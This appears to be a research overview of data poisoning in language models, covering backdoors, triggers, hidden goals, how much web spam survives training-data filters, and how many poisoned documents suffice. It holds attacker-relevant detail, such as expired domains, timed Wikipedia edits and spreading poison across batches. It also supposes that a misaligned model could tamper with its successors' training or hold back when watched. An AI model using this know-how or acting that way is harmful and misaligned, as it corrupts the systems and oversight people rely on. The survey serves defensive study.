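# Poisoned training data and hidden goals in language models

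## What poisoned training data is and what it can plant

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone places examples in a machine-learning system's training data to change how the trained model behaves. The crudest version lowers the model's overall performance. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of label flipping, where the attacker replaces correct answers in the training set with wrong ones. Developers notice that sort of damage, but they worry more about attacks that leave performance intact and add one unwanted behaviour.

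Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, are unusually exposed to poisoning because developers gather most of their training text from the public web. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "training data control" to mean an attacker's ability to insert or modify some of the training samples. It distinguishes this from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a finished model reads while it works. Prompt injection affects the task at hand, while poisoning alters the model itself, so every copy carries the change.

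### How developers build a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch with a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens. Given a stretch of text, a model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that came next, then changes the model's weights (its millions or billions of adjustable numbers) slightly so that the correct token would have had a higher probability. This procedure doesn't distinguish honest documents from hostile ones, so training on either makes the model more likely to produce similar text.

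Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. Many developers do not disclose what goes into it, but the Allen Institute for AI does, and its account is probably the best available picture of a modern training run. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the institute's pretraining mix held 5.93 trillion tokens. About 76% came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, about 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from code on the hosting site GitHub. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks made up 0.04%. In effect, anyone who publishes online can supply data at this stage, and almost none of these people deal with the developer.

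A shorter stage called midtraining followed, on 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected material. The published breakdown adds up to about 58% synthetic tokens, meaning that software, mostly other language models, generated them.

Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example prompts with good answers. The Olmo 3 team took prompts from existing open collections and had models write out the reasoning. Other developers depend on crowd workers and open-source volunteers for such examples, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these contributions are difficult to vet.

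Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where one answer is marked as better. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the model from before DPO as the baseline. The people who rank the answers are often paid contractors, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). An older method uses the same rankings to train a separate scoring model, then uses its scores to guide further training.

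In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an open model family for which a program scores mathematical answers by comparing them with known ones, and code earns a reward only if it passes every test. Because the model writes the text it learns from, an attacker who wanted to poison this stage would have to tamper with the tasks or the checks, which the developer supplies.

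The amount of data falls sharply from one training stage to the next. Hu and colleagues pretrained on 100 billion tokens, then used roughly 144,000 examples for SFT, 9,369 pairs for DPO and 200 tasks for RL. An outsider's text is easiest to hide in the pretraining data. In the later stages each example makes up a far larger share of the data, but few outsiders can add one.

### Backdoors, triggers and payloads

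Suppose a prankster publishes a few hundred web pages of invented travel advice. They read like ordinary travel pages, except that every answer to a question about a lighthouse ends by praising pickled herring. A developer's crawler collects the pages, and the model trained on them learns to do the same. The pages are the poison. The mention of a lighthouse is the trigger, the condition in the input that sets off the behaviour. The praise of herring is the payload, which is what the model does when the trigger is present. The planted behaviour as a whole, which stays inactive until the trigger appears, is a backdoor.

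Researchers have used whole sentences and even writing styles as triggers, as well as single words. Hu and colleagues also tested a general kind of file path that would appear naturally on the intended victim's computer, so the attacker would not have to be near the machine.

If a developer tests the herring model on mathematics, programming and general knowledge, none of the questions will mention a lighthouse, so the model will do as well as it would have without the poisoned data. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for an identical model trained on clean data. On 300 ordinary command-line requests, the poisoned models produced the payload in 0.0% of samples. Adding more ordinary questions helps very little, because if one prompt in a million contains the trigger by chance, a test set of ten thousand has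 about a 1% chance of including it. The developer can't test for the trigger directly without knowing what to look for.

### Four things that poison might plant

An attacker could try to plant anything from the trivial to the very ambitious, and these differ mainly in how much the model must work out for itself.

The simplest payload is a fixed response, where the model gives the same output, or nearly the same, each time the trigger appears, as with the line about herring. Hu and colleagues planted a payload of this kind, a single harmful command. They leave open whether anyone could plant lasting behaviour that does not reduce to a memorised string.

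Poison might also plant a false belief or a preference, neither of which needs a trigger. The herring model might tell travellers that herring cures seasickness, or rank herring restaurants above better ones. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, treats broad political bias as the least worrying form of subversion because evaluators can uncover it by asking about politics repeatedly. That seems right for a bias that affects many answers, but the argument is less convincing for a false belief about an obscure chemical or company, because no evaluator would think to ask about it.

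A more ambitious attack plants a conditional way of acting. The trigger switches on a general behaviour, and the model fits the details to the case. Asked to plan a trip to a lighthouse, the herring model would choose a route past the herring stalls and give a plausible reason for each detour. A more serious example would be a coding agent that recognises a certain client's software and writes a different subtle flaw into each program. An auditor cannot search for the payload as a piece of text, because its form changes each time.

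The most extreme case is a hidden goal, an aim that the model pursues across varied situations, choosing its own actions, without its developer knowing. A model with the goal of enriching the herring trade would not need a trigger. It would look for ways to help the trade even when giving tax advice or planning school menus, and might hold back when it seemed that someone was checking. If the aim is to serve a particular person or organisation, researchers call it a secret loyalty, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes as intentional and undisclosed. The post *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* argues that a model that favours some entity, or adopts a persona on cue, is still far from one that reasons strategically in a principal's interests.

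Most experiments try to plant fixed responses, beliefs or preferences. Some try to plant conditional ways of acting, and few try to plant hidden goals. Hu and colleagues observe that earlier studies that poisoned pretraining data looked only at what chatbots write, not at what agents do. A high success rate in such a study is good evidence about the planted behaviour, but rather weak evidence about whether the same method could give a model an aim of its own.

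### How researchers measure poison and its effect

The amount of poison can be given as a poison count, the absolute number of poisoned examples, or as a poison rate, their share of the training data, measured in tokens unless a source states otherwise. In their most dilute run, Hu and colleagues mixed 2,500 poisoned documents into 100 billion tokens, a rate of 0.0005%, or one token in 200,000. In the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, the same documents would make up about one token in 12 million. The rate would be sixty times lower with the same count, so whether the attack became weaker would depend on which number determines success. Researchers long tended to think in rates, and *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) recorded the amount of poison in each study as a percentage. The count now looks at least as important, since Davies and Gal (2025), in *Poisoning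 Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, report backdoors from as few as 250 documents in both small and much larger models.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the planted behaviour appears. It needs a control, because a model might produce the behaviour without the poisoning or the trigger. Hu and colleagues gave the triggered prompts to clean models, which never produced the behaviour. They also gave poisoned models prompts without the trigger, and the behaviour appeared in at most 0.06% of samples.

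It also matters what counts as one test. A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can set off the backdoor on one attempt and not on the next. Pass@1 is the success rate per single attempt. Pass@k counts a prompt as a success if any of k attempts shows the behaviour, and Hu and colleagues report Pass@32 as their main figure. Their reason is that an agent in use meets the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

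Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A backdoor that works in 8% of attempts can have a Pass@32, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts, of 1 − 0.92^32, or about 93%.

Real attempts are not independent. In one experiment by Hu and colleagues on a mid-sized model, Pass@1 was 10.9%, for which the formula gives a Pass@32 of about 97%, but the measured figure was 51.9%. Part of the gap comes from averaging three training runs with per-attempt rates of 1.5%, about 5.5% and 25.7%. Applying the formula to each run separately and averaging the results still gives about 74%. The rest of the gap suggests that successes cluster, with some prompts triggering the backdoor repeatedly and others hardly ever. Running one prompt 32 times therefore reveals less than the formula implies, so auditors should vary their prompts.

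### Who might poison a model, and what they can reach

An outsider can get text into pretraining data by posting it on the web, without breaking into anything, but cannot control what happens to it afterward. Banerjee and Aarne compare this method to "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot tell whether the text will survive the developer's filters or, if it does, influence the model as intended. Outsiders can also influence post-training in a limited way. If a developer trains on users' ratings, an attacker can prompt the model to give bad answers and then rate them highly.

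Data suppliers have closer access to the training data. Contractors who rank answers, crowd workers who write them and volunteers who maintain open datasets all add material directly to SFT or DPO datasets, which are small. Each supplier normally handles only part of the data and may know little about the rest of the training run.

An insider at the developer can reach the post-training data, the filters and possibly the weights. Banerjee and Aarne stress that an insider can study the filtering software and write poison that will get past it. They also suspect that companies vet post-training data less strictly than web text. Senior staff are especially hard to guard against because they can often override security controls and give a business reason for unusual access. An insider may not even need poison. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026)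 warns that someone could swap the approved model for another just before or during deployment.

A state can combine all of these routes. It can flood public sites with text, recruit an employee or break into the company's network, and it has the money to keep trying. The main deterrent is the diplomatic damage that exposure would cause.

The last possible attacker is an AI system that generates training data. Such a system can directly influence its successors, because more than half of a midtraining mix is synthetic and models write the reasoning that later models learn from. Forethought, like Banerjee and Aarne, counts a misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, among the possible attackers. Such a model might tamper with the next model's training to pass on those aims.

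Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely attackers. They largely discount criminals because they think ransomware and theft pay better for less effort. These are judgements, not based on a count of incidents. The one about criminals now looks doubtful, because a few months later Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that made an agent run an attacker's program on the user's own machine, which a thief would want.

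### The order of the defender's decisions

Before collecting any data, a developer has to estimate how much hostile text each kind of supplier could get into it, and compare that with the amount an attack needs. The developer must also decide which planted behaviours to take seriously, because a filter or test designed for fixed responses may do nothing against a hidden goal. The developer then has to judge how far later training can be relied on to remove whatever was planted. If it can't be relied on very far, the developer has to depend more on filtering the data and keeping tamper-proof records of its origin. Those records have to begin before training does, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them afterwards.

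After training, the developer must decide how thoroughly to search the model for hidden behaviour. A search that finds nothing may only mean that no test contained the trigger. If the search finds hidden behaviour, the developer must either repair the model or retrain it from an earlier point. Outside auditors often get involved only after training, when they have to work from the finished model and whatever records the developer kept.

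## Estimate how much hostile text can reach the training set

For years, most researchers studying data poisoning assumed that an attacker could already change part of the training set, and studied the effect on the model. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get data into a training set in the first place. They found two weaknesses in how people collect and share large datasets.

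### Expired addresses and timed edits

Attackers could tamper with collections of captioned images by buying expired domain names. These collections are too large to share as files and often raise copyright problems, so a maintainer publishes a list of web addresses and each user downloads the pictures separately. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone who buys one can put a different picture at the old address, which later users of the list will download. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of images. They also bought some expired domains, logged the visitors, and counted more than 800 downloads over six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

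They searched two collections for signs that anyone had already done this and found no convincing case. The one domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator who was using it to show adverts. Several maintainers have since added protections.

The other weakness matters more for language models. Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and instead publishes a full copy twice a month. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if the copying program reaches the article first, the vandalism stays in that copy permanently. The program ran on a predictable schedule, so an attacker could make an edit just before it copied the article. Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of editing records that 6.5% of well-timed edits would end up in the copy.

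Carlini and colleagues describe this as being able to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, but 6.5% is the success rate per edit. Someone would have to edit every article to poison that share of the encyclopedia, and they accept that account bans and limits on editing speed would prevent this. A small attack is more plausible. At the same success rate, poisoning 250 articles would take about 3,850 edits, though even that many might attract attention. The 6.5% figure rests on past records alone, because they made no test edits for ethical reasons. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

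Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words for BERT, an early language model, but it is a tiny part of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, most of which came from Common Crawl. For a developer today, whether an attacker can add text to other people's ordinary web pages matters more than whether they can add it to Wikipedia.

### Following a comment into the training set

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied public comment sections, such as those under blog posts. Their attacker has no inside access and doesn't know which pages a developer will use, and so leaves comments on a great many, much as a spammer would. To estimate how much of this would reach a training set, they devised a method called HALFLIFE, which multiplies three probabilities:

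P(included) = P(page accepts outside text) × P(crawler captures it) × P(curation keeps it)

The second and third probabilities apply only to text that has got through the earlier steps.

To find out how many pages accept outside text, Graf and colleagues searched 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release for the code of known comment systems. They found such code on 3.4% of the pages.

Whether hostile text is captured depends on what the crawler saves and on what remains after a program extracts the page's main text, dropping menus and other clutter. Graf and colleagues worked with saved pages instead of posting on real sites. They replaced the existing comments with poison (question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words) and ran the text extractor that the Allen Institute uses. The poison was still there in 71.9% of cases.

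Developers then throw away most of what is left. Graf and colleagues used the public filters from Dolma 3, the dataset behind Olmo 3. Heuristic filters discard pages by fixed rules, for example if a page comes from a blocklisted site, is too short, repeats itself or contains too many symbols. These kept 28.8% of the pages. The language filter keeps a page if a small classifier puts the probability that it is in English above 65% and it contains at least two very common English words. It kept 40.4% of the remaining pages. The quality filter scores each page with another small classifier and compares the score with a threshold for the page's topic. It kept 47.1% of the pages that reached it. Together the three filters kept 5.5%, and removing duplicate pages afterwards made no difference.

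Starting from a million randomly chosen pages, the numbers fall as follows.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment system | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes heuristic filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The result is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with 250 documents. At this rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages for 250 to survive, which is feasible with automated commenting software.

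Most of those tries would fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who went only to pages that have one would need about 6,300 comments, which seems a better guide to the effort involved. But the 3.4% figure understates how hard it is to find pages that take comments from strangers. In a larger count by Graf and colleagues, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems, or 23%, accepted posts without an account. If the attacker never created accounts, the overall probability would fall to about 0.03%, and the attacker would have to search about 820,000 pages to post the same number of comments.

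The filters removed poisoned pages at about the same rate as unpoisoned ones. Pages with their original comments passed curation 7.2% of the time and poisoned pages 5.5%, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. The filters assess a whole page, so a short comment hardly alters its score. Survival also did not improve significantly when Graf and colleagues had a language model revise the comments over several rounds, using the results of earlier attempts. This kind of curation reduces the amount of hostile text mostly because it discards so many pages of every sort.

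Adverts also let strangers put text on other people's pages, but HALFLIFE finds that they have practically no chance of reaching the training set. Adverts load only when a browser runs the page's code. Common Crawl's crawler does not run that code, so it receives an empty slot. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in the archive and found no text adverts. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, 75.9% of the slots held the advert inside a sealed frame that text extraction cannot read. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but all of it was the advertising network's own filler or stray code.

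Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. Gibberish meant to make a model malfunction survived in 1.2% of documents. Harmful answers survived in 70.0%, but the trigger that accompanied them survived in 6.7%. Claims that one company was better than another, written in ordinary sentences, survived in 65.3%.

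Rewriting therefore seems to protect well against backdoors with odd triggers but poorly against false beliefs. The trigger in these results was a meaningless string of letters. An ordinary topic used as a trigger, like the lighthouse in the herring example, would probably survive rewriting more often.

### What the 0.13% leaves out

Some of the factors missing from the formula would make the attack harder. Graf and colleagues detected comment systems from the code of saved pages, which cannot show whether a spam filter or a moderator would delete the comment. They also used pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, but a real attacker needs the crawler to return after the comment is posted. A developer may also train on only part of the text that survives curation, which reduces the amount of poison proportionally.

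More of an attacker's text would get through on carefully chosen sites than on the average page. The English filter causes much of the loss, and a developer building a multilingual model would not use it in this form. Graf and colleagues suspect that smaller languages are more exposed, because the same number of comments makes up a larger share of the online text in those languages.

It is also unclear whether 250 surviving pages would be enough, because Souly and colleagues used documents constructed for the attack, whereas here each page contains one short comment in someone else's text.

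The largest uncertainty is about developers who keep their methods secret. They may use their own crawlers, license much of their data and apply filters that no outsider has seen. HALFLIFE has only been run on one open pipeline, so its 0.13% might be far too high or too low for a closed one. But the method inserts poison into saved pages, so a developer can repeat it privately on its own crawl and filters without posting anything online.

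### Ways in after pretraining

Hardly any of these losses apply to someone who supplies post-training data directly. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack in which a contributor to a crowdsourced dataset submits poisoned examples, knowing only the dataset's subject, such as mathematics or code. The examples are meant to make the finished model reveal the rest of the dataset when the attacker questions it. They don't have to be picked up by a crawler, so their chance of inclusion depends almost entirely on how carefully the developer reviews submissions.

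An example that gets into a popular public instruction dataset can reach developers who have never heard of the person who wrote it. Carlini and colleagues noticed something similar with images. People rarely downloaded the largest collections whole, because they used them mainly to build smaller ones.

An attacker can poison preference data without writing any text. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) distinguishes attacks that change the labels on existing pairs of answers from attacks that add new pairs. A contractor hired to rank answers can only change labels, but this may be enough. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes the RankPoison attack, in which a hostile annotator reverses some rankings so that the model writes unusually long answers whenever a trigger word appears.

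*SAFER* (2025) reports that one group of researchers planted backdoors through DPO by poisoning only 0.5% of the preference data, and another manipulated models by flipping only 0.3% of the labels. Applied to the 9,369 pairs that Hu and colleagues used for DPO, those percentages would amount to about 47 poisoned pairs or 28 flipped labels, which a single annotator could produce in a day. The percentages come from other models and datasets, so these counts are only rough estimates, but they suggest that a developer should limit how many labels any one person can supply.

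Text from other models is harder to assess. A model may rewrite a poisoned web page, and the paraphrasing test suggests that a plain false claim would often survive. The model that writes the data might also be compromised. If it has a backdoor, it would produce the payload only when the trigger happened to occur in its prompts, so most backdoors would probably not reach the data. A bias that needs no trigger could affect everything the model writes, which could be a great deal of text in a mostly synthetic midtraining mix like Olmo 3's.

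### What has turned up in real training data

People are already publishing text to spoil training data. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced the output of several such projects. One of them, Poison Fountain, generates plausible text and code with deliberate errors. Website owners can serve this material to crawlers in place of their own pages. Its members work for major US AI companies, according to a source cited by Futurism. Another, Nepenthes, is a tarpit, an endless maze of generated pages meant to waste crawlers' time.

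In the Common Crawl releases for January to June 2026, Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from Poison Fountain, Nepenthes and a blogger's home-made tarpit. Nepenthes accounted for 495 of them and Poison Fountain for 14. One Nepenthes page had also reached FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset. The total is tiny compared with the roughly 2 billion pages in each monthly release, and every document came from a site run by the tool's developer. An independent website running Poison Fountain did not appear in the archive. Zhang and colleagues could not check commercial crawls because the companies that run them don't publish what they collect.

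Curation might not stop this material if more of it arrived. Zhang and colleagues had three people check 322 Poison Fountain documents, and 68% contained at least one error. They also ran the service's code through the public filters for StarCoder2, a family of code models, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code. StarCoder2 takes its code from repositories rather than web pages, so somebody would first have to upload the faulty code, but Zhang and colleagues mention a tool that already automates this. However, the errors have no common trigger or message, and at the present volume they are unlikely to plant anything in particular or even make a model noticeably worse.

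State propaganda is a more serious candidate because it repeats the same claims many times. The Pravda network, for example, is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish in bulk. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, believe that influencing language models is almost certainly one of its purposes. Their report, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), found that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

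DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned from these pages. It needed a large pretrained model without post-training, and it chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, whose training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed. DFRLab instead tested the model on a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT that made false claims about US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Given the article's opening sentence, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times during 2023.

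This is strong evidence that the article was in the training data. It is weaker evidence of successful poisoning, because a model can recite a text without repeating its claims when answering questions, and DFRLab did not test whether the claims appeared in such answers. RT may also have written the article only for human readers.

DFRLab's negative results are also hard to interpret. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, but the model reproduced none of the text that DFRLab tried. Meta may have filtered the pages out, or their text may not have recurred often enough in the training data for the model to memorise it. The negative result for Glassbridge, a network of pro-Chinese sites, has a simpler explanation. Most of its pages load their text by running code in the browser, so Common Crawl had stored those pages without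 the text.

### Chatbots that search the web

Many widely reported cases of "poisoned" chatbots involve live search, where the chatbot looks up web pages while answering. A hostile page can then affect the answer without having been in any training set. The main example in Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* is a journalist who invented a ranking of technology reporters by skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours after it went online. Developers don't collect new data, train a model and release it in a day, so the chatbots must have found it by searching.

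The same confusion appears in the debate about the Pravda network. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. The network had published more than 3.6 million articles in the previous year, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presented NewsGuard's result as a finding about training data. DFRLab's count makes training data an unlikely source of the repeated claims, at least through Common Crawl, which held only 37 of the network's English articles four months before NewsGuard's report.

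*LLMs grooming or data voids?* also disputes the size of the effect. The researchers repeatedly asked four chatbots 13 questions from two countries and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, nearly always in reply to narrow questions that mainstream outlets had not covered. They blame "data voids", subjects with few reliable sources, and see little sign of deliberate manipulation. They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim but flagged it as disinformation.

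The criticism of NewsGuard's method seems fair, but the evidence against manipulation is weaker. The researchers expected a successful campaign to influence answers to a wide range of questions. A sensible propagandist would concentrate on obscure subjects, where there is little competition, and this would produce the pattern they found. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) treats data voids as something that hostile states create and exploit. On topics chosen because they were data voids, the two models it tested, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers. The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between 5% and 70%, and neither figure describes what an ordinary user would see.

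The largest of these studies, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), collected 18,263 answers to election questions from four AI search assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of their Russian answers, 9.8% of the English ones and 4.0% of the Latvian ones. The Pravda network accounted for 1% of those citations, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions. The share did not rise as the election approached. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute these citations mainly to how the assistants select sources, and they found the answers generally factual.

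An auditor can often tell the two routes apart by asking the same questions with web search switched off. If the chatbot stops repeating a false claim, it was probably finding the claim online, and the operator can block the site. If it still repeats the claim, the claim may be in the model's weights, where a blocklist has no effect.

Text written for search engines can still end up in a later training set, because much of it stays online, where a crawler gathering pretraining data could collect it. Koebler (2026) reports in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that companies selling peptides have flooded a Reddit forum with posts to influence ChatGPT and Google. In *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching*, Orr Bueno (2026) describes how a marketing firm working for the Israeli government set up a fake American think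 tank that published more than 100 reports in little over a week.

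## Estimate how many poisoned examples are enough

Souly and colleagues note that earlier work on pretraining assumed that an attacker could poison a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, regardless of model size.

That assumption made large models look safer than small ones. A common rule, Chinchilla-optimal training, is to train a model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter (adjustable weight). A model with 600 million parameters then needs 12 billion tokens, and poisoning 0.1% of them would take about 7,100 documents of 1,680 tokens, the average length that Souly and colleagues used. A model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion tokens, so the attacker would need 155,000 documents. Poisoning the same share of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix would take 3.5 million documents.

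Experiments on model size had already cast some doubt on this reassuring view. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, 2023) put 100 poisoned examples into the fine-tuning data of models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters, to make them misjudge the sentiment of text that mentioned a chosen phrase. The 3-billion-parameter model made these errors more than twice as often as the smallest one, and larger models needed less training to reach the same error rate. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, 2024) also concluded that larger models are more susceptible. But larger models normally train on more clean text too, and Wan and colleagues did not test how the mixture of clean and poisoned data affected the result.

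### 250 documents at every model size

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch to find out whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on its Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times.

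The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. This payload is crude, but researchers can measure it as soon as pretraining ends. They can't do that with a backdoor that makes an assistant comply with harmful requests, because a freshly pretrained model has not yet learned to refuse them.

To detect gibberish, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens,

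perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Random tokens have a far higher perplexity than ordinary prose. Souly and colleagues had each poisoned model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text was noticeably degraded by that point.

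The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens (250 × 1,680), which is 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack was no weaker on the largest model, even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes, most consistently in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

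The true threshold for this payload could be well below 250, because Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 250. A more serious problem is that model size and clean data grew together in the main comparison. If larger models learn more from each example, as Wan and Bowen's results suggest, that could have offset some real dilution by the clean data. The runs with half and double the usual text are evidence against this, since the extra clean data made little difference, but they cover only a fourfold range and only the two smallest models. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on the whole Olmo 3 mix would use about 23 times as much text as the experiment used for its largest model.

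### Poison spread thinly works better

In each gradient step, training averages the corrections from a batch of examples and adjusts the model's weights once. The effect of poisoned examples might therefore depend on how they are distributed across batches.

To test this without training models from scratch, Souly and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models with published copies saved at many points in training. They started with the 6.9-billion-parameter model halfway through pretraining and continued training it with poisoned examples that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied how often a batch contained poison and how much of that batch was poisoned (10%, 25% or 50%). The overall poison rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but runs had similar attack success rates after the same number of poisoned examples.

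The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples in total when they made up a larger share of each batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model has to take a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data. A thousand poisoned examples provide two such steps at 500 per batch, but ten at 100 per batch.

Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They trained Pythia on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, starting about a quarter, half and almost all of the way through pretraining. Four batches were enough each time, so the amount of clean text the model had already seen made no difference. But those four batches held about 4,100 examples (1,024 each), far more than the 250 documents in the main experiment. The payloads and models differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that each poisoned example has less effect when many are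 packed into the same batch.

An attacker who posts poisoned text on the web gets the efficient arrangement, one poisoned document per batch, without having to plan it. The 100-billion-token run by Hu and colleagues had about 127,000 batches. If 250 poisoned documents fell at random into those batches, nearly every one would be the only poisoned document in its batch.

### Counts in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning lets researchers vary the clean data with much less computation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. They mixed the poisoned examples with others to make datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For each poisoned example, they included one in which the model refused a harmful request without the trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success,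 even though the clean data grew a hundredfold.

They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and found the same pattern, although the attack took more poisoned examples on this model. They also planted the German-switching backdoor in it, and its success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

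Other training choices mattered more than the amount of clean data. One was the learning rate, which sets how far each gradient step moves the weights. On a dataset of 1,000 examples, a sixteenfold increase in the learning rate cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. Another was the order of the data. Poisoned examples worked best when spread throughout training and mostly failed when they all came at the start, because the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor.

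Souly and colleagues also searched for an equation that would fit each set of results. For the German-switching runs on GPT-3.5 they found

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

where n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. Solving for k gives

k = log(log(n/2) / log(1/success rate)) / log(1/0.9)

The dataset size is inside two logarithms, so it has little effect. For 80% success, increasing the dataset 100-fold, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, raises the number of poisoned examples needed by about 17%. This slow growth is probably what "near-constant" should mean. The rounded constants make the absolute counts too low (the equation gives about 32 for the smallest dataset, where the real runs needed at least 50), but the 17% does not depend on the 0.9. For Pythia, the best equation did not include dataset size. Souly and colleagues warn that many other equations would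 fit their data about as well, so these are not reliable for predicting what happens at a trillion tokens.

A later experiment found a similar threshold. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) paired harmful requests containing a trigger word with only a one-word agreement. Beyond about 50 such examples, the models agreed almost every time the trigger appeared. The result changed little across datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

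Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, needed even fewer poisoned examples, adding just ten to 1,000 clean ones. They tested 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The poisoned examples taught a model to include a chosen year, animal, place or name in a certain kind of creative writing, such as a poem. Under the most favourable settings, 11 of the 12 models did this in more than 70% of tests. The average rate across all settings was 38.8%.

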